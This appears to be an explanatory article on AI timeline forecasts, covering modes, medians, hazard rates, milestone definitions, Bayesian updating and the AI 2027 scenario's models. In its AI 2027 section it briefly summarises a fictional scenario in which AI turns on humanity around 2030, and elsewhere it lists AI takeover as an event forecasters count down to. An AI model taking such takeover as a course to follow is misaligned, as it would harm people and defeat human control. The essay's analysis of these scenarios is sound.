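# Short and long AI timelines: why forecasters disagree, and when evidence narrows a forecast rather than moving it

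## What is an AI timeline forecast, and what do dates such as 2027 and 2030 refer to?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company or matching the best human experts at every kind of mental work. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two early forecasts. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has held since 2001 that there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. Most careful forecasters now attach a probability to a date, as Legg did.

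Much of the recent argument about AI timelines concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 by AI Futures Project, a small non-profit. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far outstrips people at everything. Some newspapers read the title as a confident prediction and reported a retreat when the authors began to talk about 2030. The authors had retreated, but by less than the two dates suggest, because "2027" and "2030" were answers to different questions.

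### One belief, two dates

At the start of 2026, a hypothetical forecaster divides 100 percentage points of probability among the possible arrival dates of a milestone.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end | Hazard rate, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% | 17% |
| 2028 | 12% | 36% | 16% |
| 2029 | 10% | 46% | 16% |
| 2030 | 8% | 54% | 15% |
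| 2031 | 7% | 61% | 15% |
| 2032 | 6% | 67% | 15% |
| 2033–2035 | 12% | 79% | 14% |
| 2036–2040 | 8% | 87% | 9% |
| 2041–2050 | 6% | 93% | 6% |
| Later, or never | 7% | – | – |

The second column is the probability distribution. Its peak, 2027, is the single most likely year and is called the mode. The third column is the running total of those chances, and its graph is called the cumulative curve. Percentiles come from that curve. The 10th percentile, here February 2027, is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 10%, and the 90th is the end of 2045. The 50th percentile, called the median, is the middle of 2030, because the running total rises from 46% at the start of that year to 54% at the end.

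This forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely year for the milestone, but sees a 50% chance of reaching it by 2030. Both dates come from the same forecast, which also gives a 76% chance that 2027 will end without the milestone.

The width of the forecast is the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles, nearly 19 years here. Some people use the standard deviation instead, but neither it nor the mean can be calculated when "never" is a possible outcome, which is one reason forecasters quote medians. The 10th percentile is about three and a half years before the median and the 90th is more than fifteen years after it, a shape statisticians call right-skewed. One cause is that the milestone cannot arrive in the past but can arrive very late. AI Futures Project, replying to a reader, gave another cause, that growth in computing power and in the research workforce should slow in later years.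 Suppose a forecaster's estimates of the computing power the milestone requires span a factor of a hundred. The corresponding dates span two years if computing power grows tenfold a year, but eight years if growth has slowed to tenfold every four years.

The last column of the table, which newspaper accounts leave out, gives the hazard rate. This is the chance that the milestone arrives in the next period, given that it has not arrived yet. For 2027, it is the 16% chance of arrival that year divided by the 92% chance that the milestone has not arrived before the year begins, or 17%. For 2030, it is 8% divided by 54%, or 15%. So the chance of arrival in the year halves between 2027 and 2030, while the hazard rate barely changes. This forecaster need not expect anything special in 2027. The chance of arrival is lower in 2030 mainly because the milestone can arrive only once and is more likely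 to have arrived already by then.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a starker example in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), while explaining why a realistic story needs some unlikely events. If an event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a scenario writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include it. Yet at a constant 3%, the event has about a 50% chance of happening within 23 months and an 84% chance within five years, and the first month is the single most likely one for it to happen.

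The year in the title of *AI 2027*, for example, was its authors' modal forecast at publication, and their medians were somewhat later, according to a note they added in November 2025. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) complains that *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others compared the old mode with new medians. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 in April 2025 and of December 2030 in January 2026. If 2028 means the middle of that year, the convention the authors use when they plot their old forecasts, his median moved later by about two and a half years. Measuring from the 2027 in the title makes the change look a year longer.

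The same newspapers also mistook the output of a computer model on the project's website, run with Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's opinion. A forecaster's final probabilities, after correcting for whatever the model leaves out, are called the all-things-considered forecast, and they can differ from the model's output by years. In December 2025 the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automation of coding with Lifland's settings, but Lifland's own median was mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

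### Until what?

These numbers are meaningless until the forecaster says what is supposed to arrive. The traditional answer is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything. People define AGI in so many ways that AI Futures Project has mostly replaced the term with a series of narrower milestones.

The earliest milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Formally, an AI qualifies if, placed in a present-day company with 5% of the company's computing power, it could get as much coding done alone as the human coders would without any AI. The original *AI 2027* forecasts used a somewhat stronger milestone, the Superhuman Coder (SC). AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* describes this as an AI that does the best human coder's job on AI research, faster,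 and cheaply enough to run many copies. The company would get as much done as if every one of its coders were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies.

Writing code is only part of research. Somebody also has to choose the directions, pick the experiments and make sense of the results, a skill the forecasters call research taste. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has both. Roughly, a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on a team of the best human researchers in the world without AI. This milestone matters to forecasters because AI that does AI research might speed up its own successors. (The label has changed its meaning once already. In April 2025 a SAR had to match the company's best researchers sped up 30 times and multiplied by 30; since December 2025 it has only had to match them.)

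Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, not just AI research. The *AI 2027* forecasters now mean TED-AI when they use the term AGI. Their test is whether it could automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The last milestone, artificial superintelligence (ASI), surpasses the best humans by twice as much as they surpass the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

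The time between these milestones is also uncertain. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance of getting from AC to ASI in under a year and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years. That leaves a 40% chance of a gap of three years or more, so a reader who assumes "2030" refers to the wrong milestone could badly misread the forecast.

A small change in how a milestone is defined can shift a forecast as much as choosing a different milestone. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, argues that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median wait. It splits the automation of any industry into stages. At "adequacy", machines could keep the industry running without people, however badly. Farming has not reached this stage, because tractors do nothing without farmers. At "parity", removing the machines would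 do more damage than removing the people. At "supremacy", people are a net hindrance, as they already are to a chess computer. For AI research, Planned Obsolescence guesses that adequacy is at most a couple of years off, parity perhaps a couple of years further, and supremacy within another year. Someone who agreed with all three guesses could truthfully give any of three dates for "automated AI research". AC is a parity milestone for coding, so it doesn't mean that human programmers have become useless, which would be a much stronger claim.

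Surveys show the same sensitivity most strongly. According to AI Futures Project's account of a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. It is hard to see how full automatability could come 69 years after machines outperform humans at everything. The answers also depended heavily on whether respondents gave a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability. Many respondents probably had no settled distribution to report.

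Some dates refer to consequences of AI rather than to an ability. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists events people may be counting down to, such as a visible effect on the physical world, open takeover by AI, human extinction, or a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A single record can mix different targets without readers noticing. AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's medians contains a 2020 statement about the point of no return, a 2023 estimate of when 99% of fully remote jobs will be automatable and, by 2026, a forecast for TED-AI. The record is useful and its broad movement is surely real, but a one-year shift between two entries may only reflect a change in what is being forecast.

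### If nobody slows it down

A forecast can also be conditional. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they had never been clear whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if development went as fast as the technology allowed. Their documentation implied the first, but some of them had been assuming the second, which they then adopted. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027, provided there was no substantial deliberate slowdown.

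This is a conditional forecast, and turning it into an ordinary one takes a further estimate:

P(by 2030) = P(no slowdown) × P(by 2030, if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by 2030, if slowdown)

Suppose the invented table above assumes no slowdown, so that the chance by the end of 2030 is 54%. The forecaster also sees a 25% chance that governments or companies hold development back, which would lower the chance by the end of 2030 to 20%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 54% + 0.25 × 20%, or about 46%, and the median moves into 2031 even though nothing about the technology has changed.

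The authors have a good reason to state the forecast this way, because they hope to prevent the event they predict, and the November post also calls for a pause. If the forecast already factored in their success, policymakers would learn less from it about what happens if they do nothing. But the proviso makes the forecast harder to check. If governments halt large training runs in mid-2027 and no SAR appears, that won't show the forecast was wrong. It is also unclear how much delay counts as substantial.

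### One person's doubt and several people's quarrel

The invented table shows the spread within one person's forecast, but forecasts also differ between people. The word "uncertainty" often covers both. Here it means the width of one person's distribution, and "disagreement" means the difference between people's distributions. The August 2026 forecasts for AC, all conditional on full speed, show both.

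| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3 years |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 43 years |

These three people work together and share a model. Their medians are 26 months apart, a small gap compared with Lifland's own 43-year range of uncertainty. They nearly agree on how soon AC might come, with 10th percentiles within five months of each other, but their 90th percentiles for how late it might come are forty years apart. A headline comparing only their medians would miss this.

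In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes the disagreement among informed people from the wide range of dates that many of them individually consider plausible. Ord's own range is wide. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he gave a median of 2038 for AI that could transform the world, but would not rule out its arrival within nine months.

An outsider who trusts several forecasters equally can pool their forecasts with equal weight. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the pooled forecast is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. If two forecasters have average dates of 2030 and 2040, each with a standard deviation of 3 years, the pooled variance is 9 + 25 = 34, which gives a standard deviation of 5.8 years. If each forecaster's standard deviation then falls to 1 year but the average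 dates stay the same, the pooled standard deviation falls only to 5.1 years, so the outsider is hardly better informed about the date.

As of late 2026, published dates range from 2027 to around 2040. Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody slows development, while Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil's median for full automation is around 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). These dates refer to different milestones, so only part of the gap between them is disagreement.

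## When does new evidence narrow a forecast, and when does it move it?

If three colleagues who share a model can have forecasts 3, 23 and 43 years wide, the same evidence is unlikely to affect all three in the same way. Its effect depends on the shape of the forecast beforehand as well as on the evidence itself. Under Bayes' theorem, a forecaster multiplies the probability of each possible arrival date by how probable the evidence would be if that date were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Statisticians call the forecast before this step the prior and the forecast after it the posterior.

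### A clue with a known error

Suppose a forecaster's prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 2032 and a standard deviation of 4 years, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 2028 and 2036. The forecaster then sees a new signal, such as a trend in test scores that would reach the required level in a particular year if it continued. Extrapolations like this are often wrong, and the forecaster thinks their errors are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 years.

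Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Conjugate priors*, a set of notes for a statistics course at MIT, work out the update for this case. It is easiest to write in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance:

posterior precision = prior precision + signal precision

posterior mean = prior mean + k × (signal − prior mean)

k = signal precision ÷ posterior precision

The difference in brackets is the surprise, and k is the share of the surprise that the forecaster accepts. The posterior mean is therefore an average of the old mean and the signal, weighted by the forecaster's confidence in each (Cook, 2026, *Posterior mean*).

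Here both precisions are 1/16. They add up to 1/8, so the posterior variance is 8 years squared, the standard deviation is 2.8 years, and k is one half. If the signal points to 2032, the forecaster keeps the date and becomes surer of it. If it points to 2028, the mean moves to 2030 and the standard deviation still falls to 2.8. The table repeats the calculation for better and worse signals. (Decimals are fractions of a year, so 2028.5 is the middle of 2028.)

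| Standard deviation of the signal's error | k | New standard deviation | New mean if the signal is 2032 | If it is 2028 | If it is 2044 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.8 | 1.8 years | 2032 | 2028.8 | 2041.6 |
| 4 years | 0.5 | 2.8 years | 2032 | 2030.0 | 2038.0 |
| 8 years | 0.2 | 3.6 years | 2032 | 2031.2 | 2034.4 |

Each row has only one figure for the new standard deviation because, in this model, the date the evidence points to affects how far the forecast moves but not how much it narrows. The narrowing depends on the quality of the evidence.

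More signals narrow the forecast further, but with diminishing returns. Three signals of the middle quality reduce the standard deviation from 4 years to 2, and it takes fifteen in total to reach 1, provided that their errors are independent. The forecast narrows even if the signals disagree. If one points to 2028 and the next to 2036, the mean goes from 2032 to 2030 and back to 2032, while the standard deviation falls to 2.3 years. Anyone who compared only the first and last forecasts would see more confidence in the same date and miss that the date had moved twice.

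The model gives odd results when the evidence is very surprising. Orloff and Bloom work through an example in which the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the observation is 6.5 with an error variance of 4/9. That observation is more than five standard deviations away from what the forecaster should have expected, yet the formula moves the mean to 4.5 and cuts the standard deviation almost in half. A sensible person would wonder whether the prior or the error estimate was wrong, but the formula treats both as known.

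### Why nobody can plan to narrow without moving

The figures above describe a forecaster who has already seen the signal. A forecaster who is still waiting for it can use an identity called the law of total variance:

variance now = expected variance afterwards + expected squared move of the mean

In the example, the forecaster knows in advance that the signal will cut the variance from 16 to 8. The other 8 is the variance of the updated mean, so the forecaster should expect the mean to move by 2.8 years (root mean square). The forecaster can't predict the direction, because anyone who expected to end up with a later date would already have reason to adopt a later date today.

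So it is inconsistent to expect to be much surer of the date in a year and also expect the date not to change much. The forecast can still narrow without moving much if the evidence comes out about as expected, but nobody can know beforehand that it will. In the example, there is a 14% chance that the mean will move by less than half a year in either direction, and a 48% chance that it will move by more than two years.

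The identity also holds over a long run of revisions if you add up the squared moves. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use it to test whether people revise their beliefs rationally, and illustrate it with two tosses of a fair coin. A spectator starts out 25% confident that both will be heads. The uncertainty in a yes-or-no belief of p is p(1 − p), which here is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to zero, for a total squared movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to either 0 or 100%, for a total of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average total is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

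The hypothetical forecaster at the start gave a 54% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. The question will be settled by then, so the expected sum of squared changes in the forecast is 0.54 × 0.46, or about 0.25. Ten changes of 16 percentage points each would produce that total. Large swings in the forecast would therefore be normal and wouldn't show that the forecaster was careless.

Variance is no use to a forecaster who allows for "never", but there are other measures of uncertainty. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) prove a similar balance for every measure that corresponds to the expected loss, in some decision, from not knowing the truth. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which forecasters quote much more often, is not such a measure. For example, a forecaster might give 91% to 2028 and 9% to 2050. Both percentiles fall in 2028,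 so the gap is zero. A coming study has a 55% chance of ruling out 2050 and a 45% chance of raising its probability to 20%, which would push the 90th percentile out to 2050. The expected gap after the study is about ten years, even though the expected variance falls. Real forecasts are smoother than this, but their percentile gaps still aren't guaranteed to shrink on average.

### Evidence that leaves a forecaster less sure

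A bell curve poorly describes the forecast of someone who is unsure which of two accounts of AI is right. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% probability to a "fast" hypothesis, in which present methods lead straight to the milestone, and 10% to a "slow" one, in which those methods lack something important. Under the fast hypothesis, the date has a mean of 2028 and a standard deviation of 1 year. Under the slow one, it has a mean of 2040 and a standard deviation of 5 years.

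The AI companies then let their systems run research projects without supervision. The projects have a 90% chance of succeeding if "fast" is true and a 10% chance if "slow" is. The forecaster applies Bayes' theorem by multiplying the odds between the two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. If the projects fail, the ratio is 9 to 1 in favour of "slow". The odds were 9 to 1 in favour of "fast", so they are now 50–50.

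| | Chance of this result | Probability of "slow" | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | 10th–90th percentile gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the projects | – | 10% | 2029.2 | 2028.1 | 4.0 years | 3.9 years |
| Projects succeed | 82% | 1% | 2028.1 | 2028.0 | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| Projects fail | 18% | 50% | 2034.0 | 2030.0 | 7.0 years | 17.1 years |

Failure moves the mean by almost five years and also widens the forecast, because the forecaster must now take two possibilities seriously, where one had been dominant. Averaged over the two results, the variance still falls from 16.4 to 11.3. By the law of total variance, the difference of 5.1 equals the expected squared change in the mean. Before the projects begin, the forecaster should therefore expect to become surer, but with an 18% chance of becoming much less sure.

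Someone who followed only the median would miss most of this. When the projects fail, the median rises by less than two years, while the 90th percentile rises from 2030.7 to 2044.2.

The forecast widens until the probability of "slow" reaches about 58%, then narrows. A second result that favoured "slow" by 9 to 1 would raise its probability to 90% and bring the standard deviation down to 6 years, and a third would bring it down to 5.1. Further evidence for "slow" can't bring the standard deviation much below 5 years unless some of it also bears on the date within the slow story.

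Statisticians know the effect well, though it surprises many of their readers. In a comment on *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* (Cook, 2026), Jonathan Rougier describes a mixture much like this one, in which an observer is 99% sure of a precise hypothesis and sees something that fits the vague one. *Adding more information can make the variance go up* (2011), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, reaches the same result in a different way. When an observer is unsure how widely a quantity varies, an extreme observation is evidence that it varies a lot. One reader adds an example from election forecasting. A new poll usually makes the forecast more certain, but a poll showing that opinion is more volatile than the model had assumed can make it less certain, because opinion could change more before election day.

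This second route means that news of faster progress can also widen a forecast. Suppose a forecaster has a mean of 2040 and is 90% sure that the right standard deviation is 2 years, but allows a 10% chance that it is 8. The overall standard deviation is 3.2 years. A signal with an error of 4 years then points to 2028. That is very improbable if the right standard deviation is 2 years, so the probability that it is 8 rises from 10% to 45%. The mean moves to 2034, and the overall standard deviation grows to 4.5 years. If the signal had pointed to 2040 instead, the overall standard deviation would have fallen to 1.9 years. One impressive result may therefore give a forecaster with long timelines reason to expect the milestone sooner but be less certain of the date.

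### Lifland's answer, and the long right tail

Around New Year 2026, a reader asked on the AI Futures Project's blog whether, in the median case, a year of data should reduce uncertainty about when an Automated Coder will arrive, and by how much. Eli Lifland gave no amount but replied that "in expectation it should go down or else we're messing something up", though it could easily go up. Lifland expected to be at least slightly more confident if the new data made timelines look shorter or about the same, but said the team might become less confident if timelines looked longer.

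The law of total variance is the first half of the answer, and the table of research projects is one illustration of the second half. Lifland's own explanation was that a later forecast spreads the uncertainty over more years in the right tail, partly because of the distribution's shape and partly because growth in computing power and staff is expected to slow.

There is a general result behind the point about shape. Dew-Becker, Giglio and Molavi (2025), in *The Inherent Nonlinearity in Learning*, study an observer who receives a steady stream of small, noisy signals. When the quantity being estimated is fixed, their equations come down to this:

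change in mean = (variance ÷ noise variance) × surprise

change in variance = (third moment ÷ noise variance) × surprise − a steady decline

The third moment is the average cubed difference from the mean. It is positive when the long tail lies to the right, as it does in most AI forecasts, zero for a bell curve, and negative when the long tail lies to the left. When it is positive, a surprise towards later dates adds to the variance and a surprise towards earlier dates reduces it. This is because a later surprise makes the long tail more probable, and dates there are far apart. More data also steadily reduces the variance, but a large enough surprise towards later dates outweighs that reduction. Dytso, Poor and Shamai (2021), in *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise*, prove the matching result for a single observation with bell-curve error.

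Dew-Becker and his co-authors were writing about shares, where the long tail is on the other side because investors fear crashes. Their theory implies that bad news should lower prices and increase uncertainty at the same time. In daily American data since 1990, the correlation between the market's return and the change in its volatility is −0.78. Other mechanisms may contribute to that figure, but its negative sign matches the theory's prediction. The authors also point out that the mathematics is not specific to finance.

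Lifland's remark about smearing also applies to everyday waiting times, which people are often unsure of by some factor. Suppose a forecaster expects to wait 4 years, give or take a factor of two, so that the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2 and 8 years away, a gap of 6 years. New evidence raises the median wait to 6 years and reduces the factor to 1.75. The percentiles are now 3.4 and 10.5 years away, so the gap has grown to 7.1 years even though the factor has shrunk.

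It works in the other direction as well. If the median wait drops from 4 years to 2 and the factor stays at two, the gap halves to 3 years, even though the forecaster is no better at judging waits. So when a forecast moves earlier and narrows, the move itself may explain the narrowing. The August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder are a partial example. Daniel Kokotajlo's was both earlier and far narrower than Lifland's. Counted from August, Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was roughly ten times as far away as his 10th, while Lifland's was roughly fifty times as far. The earlier date explains some of the difference in width, but Lifland was also much less certain in proportion to the wait.

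### Trimming the tails

Some evidence narrows a forecast without moving its median. The median stays the same only if the evidence is equally probable whether the milestone comes before or after that date. To narrow the forecast as well, the evidence must be less probable under the extreme dates on both sides than under the dates in the middle.

A result that falls on an existing trend probably narrows a forecast, because it counts against both a sudden surge in AI's abilities and a stall. Separate findings can also narrow a forecast when combined. For example, an inspection might show that no company has a nearly finished automated coder, which makes the earliest dates less likely, while an experiment might show that the supply of training data is holding up, which makes the latest dates less likely.

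Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027–2028, 30% to 2029–2031, 30% to 2032–2035 and 20% to 2036–2051, spread evenly within each period. The median is the start of 2032. Evidence that is half as probable under the first or last period as under the middle two cuts that period's weight in half before rescaling.

| Weight removed | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
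| None | 2028.0 | 2032.0 | 2044.0 | 16.0 years |
| Half of the earliest period | 2028.8 | 2032.7 | 2044.8 | 16.0 years |
| Half of the latest period | 2027.9 | 2031.5 | 2037.6 | 9.7 years |
| Half of both | 2028.6 | 2032.0 | 2039.2 | 10.6 years |

Removing half of each tail cuts the gap by a third, and all of that reduction comes from the late tail. Evidence against the earliest dates moves this forecast later without narrowing it, because rescaling gives some of the removed probability to the distant years. Evidence against the latest dates narrows it by more than six years and moves the median by only half a year. For a right-skewed forecast like this one, evidence about whether progress might stall for decades therefore reduces the width much more than evidence about whether something dramatic will happen next year, which gets most of the public attention.

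### A year in which the milestone does not arrive

Even if a forecaster reads nothing all year, one piece of evidence is unavoidable: the milestone has arrived or it hasn't. If it hasn't, the forecaster must delete the year that has passed and rescale the rest. Write F(t) for the original probability of arrival by date t, and s for today's date. Then:

P(arrival by t, given none by s) = (F(t) − F(s)) ÷ (1 − F(s))

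How a year without the milestone changes the forecast depends on the hazard rate. If the rate is a constant 15% a year, the median wait is 4.3 years and the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is 13.5 years. If the milestone hasn't arrived a year later, both figures are the same, so the median date has moved back a year and the forecast is no narrower. This doesn't contradict the law of total variance, because all of the expected narrowing came from the 15% chance that the milestone would arrive during the year and end the uncertainty.

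A forecast spread evenly from the start of 2027 to the start of 2037 behaves differently. If 2027 passes without the milestone, the range narrows from ten years to nine, and the median moves half a year later, from the start of 2032 to the middle of 2032. The hazard rate rises every year, from 10% in 2027 to 100% in 2036, because the forecaster is certain that the milestone will arrive before 2037.

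| Forecast | Change in the median after a year without arrival | Change in the 10th–90th percentile gap |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate of 15% | 1 year later | None |
| Even spread, 2027–2037 | 0.5 years later | 0.8 years narrower |
| The hypothetical forecaster at the start, after 2026 | 0.5 years later | 0.9 years wider |
| Unknown constant hazard rate, first guess 10% | 2 years later | 8.9 years wider |

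In the first column, the median moves later at a rate equal to the current hazard rate divided by the hazard rate at the median date. The hypothetical forecaster put the hazard rate at 8% for 2026 and 15% for 2030, so the median should move about half a year later over one year, and it does, from the middle of 2030 to the end. The change in width depends on how the hazard rates at the two outer percentiles compare. The forecaster's hazard rate was 17% in the year of the 10th percentile and only 6% in the decade of the 90th, so the 90th percentile recedes faster than the 10th and the gap widens.

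The last row shows a forecaster who thinks the hazard rate is constant but doesn't know what it is, and so learns from every year of failure. Tom Davidson developed the idea in Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a study of how to forecast AGI from very little information. The forecaster chooses a probability of success for the first "trial", such as a year of research, and a number of "virtual successes" that determines how much each failure lowers the estimate. With a 10% first guess and one virtual success, the forecaster treats the estimate as if it came from one success in ten imaginary years. It falls to 1 in 11 after one real year without success, 1 in 12 after two, and so on. After the first year, the median wait has grown from 9 years to 10, so the median date is two years later than before. The gap starts at 80 years because a hazard rate this uncertain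 could be close to zero.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Davidson turned such estimates into a forecast by multiplying together the chances of failure in each year, each conditional on failure in all earlier years, and subtracting the product from one. The central result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. This is far lower than the forecasters discussed so far would give, as it should be, because the method deliberately ignores nearly everything known about AI except how long people have tried without success. The result is more useful as a starting point to update with other evidence than as a forecast for 2026.

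If a forecaster allows some chance that a milestone will never arrive, each year without it can raise the chance that it arrives the next year while lowering the chance that it ever arrives. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) discuss this in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, for cases like waiting for a bus that may not be running. People find it hard to accept. Suppose a forecaster gives 9% to each of the ten years from 2027 to 2036 and 10% to "never". If five years pass without the milestone, the chance that it arrives in the sixth has risen from 9% to 16%, but the chance that it ever arrives has fallen from 90% to 82%. If it still hasn't arrived by the start of 2036, both are 47%. The forecaster can then consistently say that the milestone is more likely than ever to arrive that year and that it may well be impossible.

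The milestone's failure to arrive always pushes a forecast later, so if the median stays the same, other evidence must have pulled it earlier. If the hypothetical forecaster reaches the end of 2026 without the milestone and still gives mid-2030 as the median, that evidence must have pulled the date half a year earlier. With a constant hazard rate, the pull would have to be a full year.

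## What did AI 2027 forecast, and what did critics of its model show?

*AI 2027* is a story with forecasts attached. In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In March 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a Superhuman Coder. OpenBrain's research then speeds up so much that its AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the leading American system, the two countries race each other, and machines do most of the economy's work by about 2029. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings. In one, the AI turns on humanity around 2030. In the other, people keep control of it, but power passes to fewer than a hundred technology executives and American officials. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote the story because it knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

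### The probabilities behind the story

AI 2027 describes events moving somewhat faster than its authors expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by co-author Scott Alexander, calls the story an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, Lifland's was 2031 for AGI, and Alexander's was somewhere between the late 2020s and the early 2030s.

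According to AI Futures Project, the year in the title was Kokotajlo's median when the team began its first draft in January 2024, and his median moved to 2028 only in February 2025, two months before publication. One of the team recalled, in a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, that it was then too late to rewrite the whole story to take place a year later. Alexander added that they также kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode. The comment also quotes a footnote from the original front page, "This scenario depicts something like our mode." As far as the commenter could remember, the front page did not give Kokotajlo's median.

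*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement containing AI 2027's numbers, used two computer models to estimate when a leading AI company would have a Superhuman Coder. Three professional forecasters from the group FutureSearch also took part. The table gives each median, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

| | Eli Lifland | Nikola Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
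| Time-horizon extension | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

These forecasts, whatever their flaws, did not confidently predict 2027. Jurkovic's final forecast, the narrowest, spanned 14 years, and Lifland's spanned at least 24. With Lifland's settings, the most likely single year was 2026 in the time-horizon model and 2027 in the other model.

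### Extending a trend in task length

The simpler model extends a trend that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had reported a few weeks earlier. METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The best system in the study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success.

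The forecasters first chose the time horizon at which an AI would count as a Superhuman Coder. Lifland thought a horizon of six months on real work would be enough. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work and need little background knowledge, so he set the threshold on METR's scale at ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. A working year is 2,000 hours, so an AI with a 15-minute horizon must double it about 16 times to reach Lifland's threshold, but only 10 times to reach Jurkovic's.

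METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three and a half months since the start of 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of four and a half months and allowed for three ways it might change as horizons grow.

| How doubling times change | Lifland's probability | Time from 15 minutes to ten years |
|---|---|---|
| They stay at 4.5 months | 45% | 6.1 years |
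| Each is 10% shorter than the one before | 45% | 3.1 years |
| Each is 10% longer than the one before | 10% | 14.0 years |

The second row is the "superexponential" curve, which grows faster than exponentially. Most of the later dispute was about this curve. The argument for it was that going from one-month to two-month tasks may take less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

The model adds about four months to each total for making the AI fast and cheap enough to run in large numbers. It subtracts about one month because companies' internal systems are better than the ones they sell.

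The times above assume that research continues at its 2024 pace, so the last step shortens them to account for AI's help with the research. Lifland estimated that AI already made algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a Superhuman Coder existed, with a smooth rise in between. The forecasters attributed half of all AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, and applied the speed-up only to the algorithmic half. With Lifland's median settings, the speed-up moved the Superhuman Coder from mid-2028 to January 2027 on the superexponential curve, and from mid-2031 to September 2028 on the exponential one.

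A computer ran the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing a value for every uncertain number from the range the forecaster had given. The forecast is the spread of the resulting dates.

### Adding up the gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the other model, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from RE-Bench, a METR test of automatically scored AI research engineering tasks, such as speeding up a piece of code. The forecasters estimated when AI would score 1.5, roughly what the best human could average with eight hours per task. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which put the date in 2026, then used their judgement to widen or shift that estimate.

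An AI that passes this test still can't replace a company's programmers, so the forecasters listed what it would lack and guessed how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. The table gives their median guesses in months.

| What the AI must still learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
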